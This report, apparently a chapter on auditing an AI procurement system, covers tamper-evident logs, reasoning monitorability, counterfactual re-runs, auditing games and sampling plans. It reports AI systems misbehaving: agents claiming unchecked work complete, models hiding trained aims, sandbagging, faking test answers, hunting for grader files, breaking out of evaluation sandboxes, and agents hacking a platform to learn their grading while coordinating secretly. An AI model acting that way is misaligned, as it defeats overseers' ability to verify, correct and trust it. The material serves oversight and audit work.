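These rules do not bind a company that buys software, and they apply to a public body only in some of its decisions, but an auditor can still usefully check an order against them. The file should contain a reason recorded before the order went out. That reason should fit the purchasing rules and the offers received, and it should be what actually produced the choice. The rule against later explanations matters especially for AI. If an official asks the purchasing system in June why it chose a supplier in March, the model composes a plausible answer from whatever text it is given. It has no memory of March beyond the saved text, so its answer deserves no more weight than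 the affidavits in *Overton Park*.

Courts also presume that officials acted properly and are reluctant to probe their reasoning. An auditor has no reason to show an AI system either kind of deference.

### What an AI system's record consists of

"The logs" of an AI system usually mean several kinds of record, which different people control.

| Part of the record | Who could have altered it | What it leaves out | What an outsider can conclude |
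|---|---|---|---|
| Action log: a timed list of what the system did | The deployer's administrators, or the system itself if its account can write to the log | Acts through channels the logging software does not cover; who permitted the act | The logging software registered these acts in this order |
| Tool calls: each request to other software, and the reply | Whoever runs the connecting software | Effects further on, such as whether the goods arrived | What the system asked for, and what reply it received |
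| Model version and settings | The deployer, and the provider that runs the model behind the version name | Unannounced changes on the provider's servers | Which system to test again, but not why it acted |
| Instructions and material received | Officials who edit the instructions, and suppliers who write the web pages the system reads | Pages that nobody saved | Whether the system disobeyed an instruction, or followed one it should have ignored |
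| Written reasoning | The model that writes it, and a provider that shows customers only a summary | Anything that affected the choice without appearing in the text | The model produced this text before it acted |

Suppose the system pays an invoice twice. The action log contains two payments, and the tool call records contain two requests to the bank. If the bank failed to answer the first request, the system may have tried again because it had no confirmation that the payment had gone through. If the bank confirmed the first payment, the fault lies with the system or its instructions. An auditor with only the action log could not tell these cases apart, and they need different repairs.

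The audit may embarrass the public body that holds most of this material, so the auditor needs a way to verify that nobody altered the record before handing it over.

### How a log reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its entries detectable, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number that acts as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. Changing one comma in the text gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same number.

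The logging software writes each event in a fixed format, joins it to the hash of the entry before it, and hashes the two together:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new event, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Each hash thus depends on the whole history. If someone changes the price in order 40,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An auditor checks the log by recomputing the chain from the beginning.

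In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) built a prototype of this kind for AI coding agents at Intel. It detects altered events and checks about 126,000 events a second. The same speed makes a chain kept entirely in-house quick to rewrite. If each of the purchasing system's 100,000 monthly decisions produces 20 events, the month's chain has two million entries. At that rate, an administrator who deletes an order could recompute every later hash in about 16 seconds, and the altered chain would pass the check.

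The remedy is to give an outsider a fingerprint of the log before anyone has a reason to change it. Every hour, the software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single number remains, called the root. It sends the root to a witness, such as the auditor or another public authority, who stores it with the time of receipt. The witness learns nothing about the orders from the root. But if an administrator later deletes an order, the log will produce a different root from the one the witness holds, and the administrator cannot take that one back.

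This tree of hashes also lets an auditor check a single order with little data. For a log of 100,000 entries, the body only has to supply the order and 17 other hashes (2¹⁷ is 131,072), and the auditor can recompute the root from them. If the body sends witnesses a new root every hour, an insider can rewrite at most the latest hour of entries without detection, or about 140 orders if the system spreads them evenly over the month. A dishonest body could keep two logs and send a different root to each witness, so the witnesses have to compare the roots they receive.

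### An intact log can still be incomplete

Hashing protects whatever the software recorded, including errors and omissions. Khan and K S examined 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026, with more than 100,000 raw records, and found several ways in which an unaltered record would mislead a reader.

Some entries described things that had not happened. Of 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded each request when it began but not its result would show all 40 as done. At the same 1.1% rate, the purchasing log would contain about 1,100 orders a month that no supplier received.

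The agents' own reports of finished work were much less reliable as proof. Agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, and in 186 of those cases (58%) they had not run a test or any other check between the edit and the report. Khan and K S estimate that 23% of whole editing episodes, with a margin of 17% to 36%, ended with no independent check after the last change. The work may still have been correct, but an auditor who counted entries marked "complete" would be counting the agents' claims. The sessions were all software development at a single company, so the figures may differ elsewhere. A purchasing system could create the same problem by recording "lowest price confirmed" without having opened the other offers.

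Records also disappear simply because tools keep a limited amount of history. Khan and K S used two megabytes of history to represent the limits of existing tools, and nearly half of the session data lay beyond that limit. A public body that keeps only recent history loses the start of a long negotiation, when the system would have read the specification.

An auditor cannot find a missing entry by studying the log, even if the hashes match, and has to start from records that other people hold. If the bank made 100,060 payments on the body's account and the log contains 100,000, then 60 payments need explaining. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in the same way, starting from suppliers' statements rather than the client's ledger. The method works for money and goods, but not for acts that leave no trace with anybody else, such as an offer the system received and never considered.

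Keeping everything forever would also be a mistake. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Their prototype avoids storing such strings by recording only the type and order of events, without their content, and disguised references to files. That log is safe to share, but an auditor could not use it to judge whether the cheapest offer won. The purchasing body would have to keep the offers in a restricted archive and put their hashes in the log, so that the auditor could open a saved offer and confirm that nobody has replaced it.

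A full record of an agent's actions can still lack what people need to hold anyone accountable for them. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on AI agents and found records of agents' actions far more often than other controls. Only one document described a clear way for an affected person to challenge an action, and it was a general proposal for contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. Most documents mentioned safeguards only vaguely. Shi and DiFranzo rated the placement of checkpoints "partial" in 40 of the 63, typically because a document promised human review without specifying when it would happen or what the reviewer would see.

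The study is limited by its hand-picked sample and by its reliance on one coder, whose work no second coder checked. A research paper about a new agent also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 documents that were not research papers had the same imbalance, with clear traces in 9, a clear checkpoint in 1 and clear recovery in none. A search for related terms also matched words about tools and traces far more often than words about checkpoints, rollback or appeals.

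Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace from accountability evidence, which is their most useful distinction for an auditor. A trace records that the system sent a message. Accountability evidence connects the message to the request that authorized it, the policy that allowed it and the person who can put it right. They suggest one identifier for each action, attached to all of these. An auditor who picks an order at random can use it to follow the payment back to the official who set the spending cap. A supplier who lost the contract could also quote the identifier in a complaint without seeing the rest of the log.

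### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. For the purchasing system, this might be a page comparing three offers. It looks like what the Court wanted in *Overton Park*, since it dates from the time of the decision and nobody wrote it for a lawsuit. But as in the census case, the stated reasons may be sensible and well supported without being what drove the choice.

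Researchers treat this as part of monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One way to measure monitorability is to change a model's input in a way that alters its behaviour, then check whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can detect the influence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026), which includes such tests, found that monitors with access to the reasoning caught more than those that saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

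A model's written reasoning can fail as evidence if the model does the decisive work without writing it down, or if it writes text to suit the reader. Researchers therefore measure how well models perform without written reasoning, and how well they can control their reasoning text when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little of this control, which makes deliberate concealment harder.

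OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), was less comforting. It studied how both abilities change with the way developers build models. Models that had learned to predict text better could reason better without writing, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on other models' text could each increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Ordinary progress may therefore weaken this evidence even if no developer intends it.

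The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its tests of models before release. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that advances in AI could degrade auditing, monitoring and the investigation of incidents. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The finding covers more than written reasoning, but it describes a trend across models, so an auditor cannot infer from it how reliable any particular purchasing system is.

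Such a trend could mislead officials. Suppose an improper influence, such as hidden text on a supplier's web page, decides 1,000 of the 100,000 monthly orders, and the written reasoning reveals it in 60% of those cases. A monitor that reads all the reasoning flags 600 orders and misses 400. If a new model's reasoning reveals the influence in only 20% of cases, the monitor flags 200 and misses 800. Detected faults have fallen by two-thirds, and officials may think the system has improved, although the influence still decides 1,000 orders a month.

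If a system writes in its reasoning that it chose a supplier because of an instruction on a web page, the auditor has a strong lead and can look for the instruction in the saved page. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that the system acted properly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from AI companies and other institutions, recommended monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods and warned that such monitoring might prove fragile.

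### Running a decision again

An auditor can test the reason a software system gives for a decision by removing that reason and seeing whether the decision changes. For example, the auditor can give the purchasing system the same offers with one fact altered, as many times as the budget allows. No court could do this in the census case, because Ross could not have decided again without the Justice Department's letter and with no memory of his first decision.

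Suppose the auditor suspects that the system favours a well-known supplier because of its name. The auditor restores the model version, settings, instructions and saved offers from March, and disconnects the ordering software so that the test places no real orders. The auditor then runs the unchanged case many times, because a language model can choose differently on identical input. Say the system picks the well-known supplier in 62 of 100 runs. The auditor next replaces the name with an invented one, keeps the price and quality the same, and finds that the system picks that offer in 41 of 100 runs. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about three times in a thousand.

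One run of each version would have been almost useless as evidence. Even if the name had no effect and the system picked the supplier 62% of the time in both versions, two single runs would disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). Repeated runs give the auditor evidence about causes that does not depend on the system's written reasoning, so they can also be used to test that reasoning. If they show that the name affected the choice, but the text always cited delivery times and never the name, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

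Vendors also use "replay" to mean something much weaker: software rebuilding the same picture of events from the same log entries. Khan and K S use it in this sense when they report that their log replays deterministically. No model makes a decision during such a replay, so an auditor cannot use it to find out what would have happened if the facts had been different.

An auditor cannot re-run a case if the provider has withdrawn the model, as Han warned in proposing that authority should shrink with the evidence. A re-run is also unreliable if the information the system used has changed and the body kept no copies. For example, the system may have read a supplier's page that now lists different prices, or used notes it had saved from earlier orders.

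Long tasks are harder to test. If the system negotiated by email, changing a fact in the first message may lead it to ask a question it never asked in March. No saved reply exists, so the auditor has to invent one, and the outcome then depends partly on what the auditor wrote. The auditor can instead restart from a saved point just before the final choice and change only what the system knew then. This tests the final choice separately, but it won't reveal any bias in how the system conducted the negotiation.

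Choosing which facts to alter is also difficult. Removing a supplier's name does little if the address and tax number still identify it, but changing all three may make the file so odd that the model reacts to the oddity or detects that it may be under test. Re-running the system also reveals only the influence of facts that somebody thought to change. An auditor who tests for names, regions and company size will not find that the system favors offers in a particular file format unless a losing supplier notices and complains.

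## Testing the system before and after it is given power

An auditor can re-run old orders to learn how the purchasing system handles cases that have already come up. Officials deciding whether to give the system power, or more power, also need evidence about how it would handle new situations. An outside auditor can gather some of this evidence with four kinds of test.

| Test | Access the auditor needs | Strongest conclusion |
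|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A way to send the model tasks, preferably with its misuse filters off | The model can do at least this much |
| Test of conduct in simulated work | The whole system, with its real instructions and tools, in an imitation workplace | Under these conditions, the system broke the rules this often |
| Search for hidden aims | Control over the model's instructions and the form of its replies, and ideally its training records | A method with a known success rate on planted flaws found nothing here |
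| Inspection of the model's internals | The model's weights, which are the numbers that training has set | The model's activity on this task involves this idea, which is a lead to follow up |

### Ability and conduct

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. The tester sets tasks with checkable answers and counts how many the model completes. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the connection customers' programs use to send requests to a model. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had completed, and METR could not use its existing tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information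 from Anthropic.

Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time. It may also be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can).

Harder tests are expensive, and testers are often short of time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Other testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, concludes that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

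The auditor should test for abilities that would defeat the public body's other controls, rather than those the body already knows the system has, such as comparing prices. In an isolated copy of the body's network, the auditor could ask the model to edit its own log or pay a supplier that isn't on the register. If the model succeeds even once, the body needs stronger limits in the software.

A test of conduct measures what the system does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The auditor connects it to a copy of the supplier register, a pretend bank and mailboxes the auditor controls. Most requests are ordinary, but some contain a trap, such as a savings target that the system can meet only by splitting a large order to stay under a cap. The auditor runs each of these cases many times with and without the trap. If the system splits orders in 30 of 200 runs with the target and 2 of 200 without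 it, the target almost certainly causes the extra splitting, and officials can change the target before the system spends any money.

An audit result applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. OpenAI points out that a cyber test run with lowered safeguards does not show how the released product ordinarily behaves. A test of how the system behaves needs to use the same filters, instructions and permissions that officials will use.

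The auditor also has to check that the imitation workplace is cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

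Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It already had the records of the fourth, but found it only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and noticed that the search had missed some runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Looking for a flaw that someone has planted

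A system can behave well in simulated work and still have a bad tendency that none of the auditor's test cases reveal. The most worrying possibility is that the system is hiding it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on models that might subvert their own developers' controls, and lists four claims a developer should be able to make: (1) training did not reward subversion, (2) strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, (3) the model never attempted it in use inside the company, and (4) people would detect subversive reasoning. An outsider who has only the finished model can check the second claim and part of the fourth. Checking the others requires records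 of training and internal use.

An audit that finds no flaws is informative only if its methods usually find the flaws that exist. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A game with four teams and one model is too small to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can play it again after learning the answer.

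Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and had an AI agent investigate them. They chose 14 behaviours for the models, including flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

The team trained each behaviour into models in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. One version of this training rewarded evasive answers, and a stronger version also penalized admissions.

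The investigator was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the flaw |
|---|---|
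| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with the opening words fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second AI model wrote the batches of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chat. The investigator often didn't use them, and it never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

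Success depended even more on how the team had trained the model. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and with these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor usually does not know which of these two groups a real system resembles.

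The averages also hide large differences between flaws. With chat alone, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. An auditor who gets a clean result should therefore search again with a different tool, because the same tool may keep missing the same flaws.

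Auditors may well do worse on natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The scoring was also generous, since an auditor who gives officials ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, has not given them a finding. Every model had a flaw, so the game did not measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound one.

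However, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model with a small budget, and much stronger investigators were available by late 2026. The results are therefore better evidence about which tools help than about how often an audit would succeed today.

### How much access is enough

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity, an auditor can attack the model more effectively, interpret what happens inside it and retrain it to reveal hidden capabilities. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

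*AuditBench* complicates the case for white-box access. Tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity into patterns that people can label. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two of the techniques that used batches of prompts and no internals succeeded in 15 of 16.

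The tool could also find good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the result as showing that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. This supports the 2024 argument where capability tests are weakest, because a sandbagging model gives a tester the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability.

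The best black-box results also required more access than the term may suggest. To use the three most successful techniques in *AuditBench*, an auditor must be able to fix the opening words of a reply, make the model write the user's side of a conversation, or feed it text outside any conversation. A vendor might not let customers do any of these. The public body could ask for this access in its contract, for its auditor only, which is a much smaller request than access to the weights.

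Developers reasonably worry that if they give outsiders the weights, someone could copy or steal them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who also argue for evaluations with more than black-box access, discuss technical safeguards for remote testing that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. The purchasing body only rents its model, so it would depend on the developer to arrange such testing.

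### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave early figures in his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The rate was 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" while they worked.

The rate was far higher when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how fast the rate is growing. A model that considers whether it is being evaluated may also decide that the work is real, or behave the same way in either case.

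Good test results are hard to interpret because some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. After the summer incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during AISI's testing, AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive of the models tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Better scores do not settle the question, because both explanations predict them.

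Evaluation awareness can make a large test equivalent to a small one. Suppose the purchasing system has a fault that affects one in fifty of its real decisions, and the auditor runs 500 simulated purchases. If awareness makes no difference, the test is almost certain to expose the fault. But if the system considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, and behaves properly whenever it does, only the other 20 runs can expose the fault. The chance that all 20 miss it is about two in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

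Models do not always behave better when they believe they are in a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described the environment as a simulation, but the models broke into real systems. A model that mistakes real work for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid, so an auditor should check, in live use as well as in tests, whether the model believes it is being tested.

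The auditor can make a test harder to recognize by building it from saved requests and offers instead of invented ones. Better still, the auditor can test the system during ordinary work. A cooperating supplier could submit an offer with a deliberate fault, such as a price that doesn't match the specification, and the auditor could cancel any order before payment. Only the fault is artificial, so the system has few clues that it is being tested. This method is safe enough only for errors that the body can reverse. An auditor with access to the weights can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes.

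### When to test, and when to test again

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that this can be too late. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. The first escapes inside OpenAI may have happened in May, well before the attack, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI.

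Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. More generally, it argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. It adds that evaluation awareness makes the final test less reliable.

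The argument about timing is convincing, since a test held after the July break-in could not have prevented it. It is less clear that earlier outside testing would have been enough, because the agents got out even with OpenAI's own staff inside the company. Apollo Research also has an interest in the conclusion, as it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI after the break-in.

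A pilot can also give a system power before an auditor has tested it. If the public body gives the purchasing system real passwords for a three-month trial and calls in the auditor at the end, the system has already had the power that the test was supposed to justify. The auditor should test it before it has any real passwords, again when it can place only small orders, and again before each increase in its authority.

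Later changes can make an earlier result useless. AISI recommends testing again after significant changes to a system, such as a new tool like web search, further training for a special field, or a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. It also lists changes outside the system, such as the publication of a new way to get more out of an existing model. If the auditor tested the purchasing system before officials let it read suppliers' websites, the test did not measure how it responds to instructions hidden on those sites.

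A single sentence can change how a system behaves. In *AuditBench*, the model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would have seen only normal behavior. A purchasing system could likewise behave well until an official adds a line to its instructions about a preferred supplier or a savings target.

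Repeating every test after every edit would be impractical. Instead, the auditor could keep a fixed set of a few hundred cases for the body to run whenever the instructions change, add tests of conduct for each new tool, and restart testing from the beginning when the model changes. The body could also run some of the fixed cases every day. A sudden shift in the answers would be a reason to ask whether the vendor had replaced the model without notice, though it would not prove that this had happened.

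### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses many of these kinds of evidence to assess whether misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that the developer did not intend, could lead its models to cause a catastrophe. Three of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that no one has found, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

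In October, Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

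Their reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable. It was also hard to establish even for the models in the report, including Mythos 5, whose abilities METR had been unable to bound with its tasks in June.

The reviewers ran no tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

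METR had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, the argument that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including its own evaluations, persuaded METR that the conclusion was right.

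Better reports would help, but the science is also immature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too imprecise for outsiders to verify, and would rather outsiders investigated the main questions themselves and published as much of the evidence as possible.

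A public body that rents a model from Anthropic could truthfully tell its council that an independent reviewer agreed the risk was low. It should also tell the council that the reviewer relied mainly on what the models could not yet do, and that the opinion does not apply to a more capable model.

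## How many decisions must be checked, and whether AI can check them

Tests show what the purchasing system does in cases an auditor has chosen. Once the system is in use, the auditor can also check its real decisions, but it makes 100,000 of them a month. If a person needs half an hour to rework an order from the original offers, checking them all would take 50,000 hours a month, or about 300 people working full time. An auditor with fewer people has to check a sample and infer what the rest are like.

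### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor picks 300 orders at random, reworks each one and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all orders were bad, each sampled order would have a 99% chance of being good, and the chance that all 300 were good would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A fault rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

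For this system, a 1% fault rate means 1,000 bad decisions a month. An official could truthfully announce that auditors checked 300 orders and found no errors even if the system made nearly 1,000 bad decisions that month. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives roughly the highest fault rate that those checks allow. That is about 1% for 300 clean checks, and lowering it to 0.1% takes ten times as many, or 3,000.

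People who inspect plants for pests have the same problem. According to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling can never prove that a pest is absent. It can only show, with a known confidence, that infestation is below some level. The guidance reports that inspectors commonly use 99% confidence for plants meant for planting, but 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

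Officials may care less about the fault rate than about whether a few very bad orders exist at all. Let N be the number of orders, d the number of bad ones and n the number the auditor checks. A random sample misses any particular bad order with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all d of them with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)^d

If the auditor will accept a probability β of missing them all, setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

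n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad order, β is 0.05.

| Bad orders among 100,000 | Orders to check | Full-time reviewers, at half an hour an order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3,000 | 9 |
| 10 | about 26,000 | 78 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 286 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, because it assumes the auditor could pick the same order twice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the excess was at most three items in all cases relevant to nuclear inspections. Reviewers' mistakes matter far more. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the bad orders they look at, 3,000 checks give a 78% chance of finding one of 100, and getting back to 95% takes about 6,000. If there is only one bad order, checking all 100,000 gives just a 50% chance of finding it. Auditing standards, such as those of Australia's AUASB,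 class reviewers' mistakes as non-sampling risk, separate from sampling risk, and a larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

### How nuclear inspectors plan their checks

An auditor who uses this formula has to choose d. Nuclear inspectors avoid an arbitrary choice by deriving it from the harm they want to prevent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but its standard agreement with states did not define the key terms of that aim. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers for four of them in 1977: the quantity that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

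The quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. Inspectors divide it by the average content of an item to find d, the number of items a diverter would have to empty. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, d is 4. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which here means checking 11, 32 or 88 containers. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's lecture *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017), material of higher strategic value gets a higher detection probability.

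The same steps work for the purchasing system. Suppose the public body decides that it must not overlook a loss of $200,000 a month, or 0.1% of its spending. If a fake supplier takes the whole $2,000 on each bad order, 100 bad orders add up to that loss, and the auditor needs to check about 3,000 orders to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. If suppliers overcharge by 1%, or $20 an order, the same loss requires 10,000 bad orders, and 30 checks are enough for the same chance.

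However, a $20 overcharge is much harder to recognize than a supplier that does not exist. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by measuring many items quickly to find empty containers, and a few precisely to find containers with a little missing. The purchasing auditor could likewise check 3,000 orders to confirm that the supplier exists and the goods arrived, and research the market price for far fewer.

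The formula also assumes that all items are the same size. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where sizes vary and a diverter takes everything from as few items as possible. In the uneven version of the purchasing example, 1,000 of the monthly orders are worth $101,000 each, so two fraudulent ones exceed the $200,000 limit. A random sample of 3,000 from all 100,000 orders would have only about a 6% chance of including either. The auditor should sample the large and small orders separately, checking 777 of the 1,000 large ones and about 1,500 of the 99,000 small ones. This requires fewer checks in total and gives a 95% chance of catching a $200,000 fraud in either group.

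The timing of inspections depends on how long someone who diverted nuclear material would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An older IAEA glossary, from 2001, sets detection goals of one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is too slow for plutonium metal, which a state could convert within ten days by the IAEA's own estimate.

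For a purchasing system, the warning time is how long the body has to stop or recover a payment. If it pays suppliers ten days after an order and cannot recover payments, an auditor who checks once a month will find most bad orders too late. The auditor would have to check at least weekly and report within a few days.

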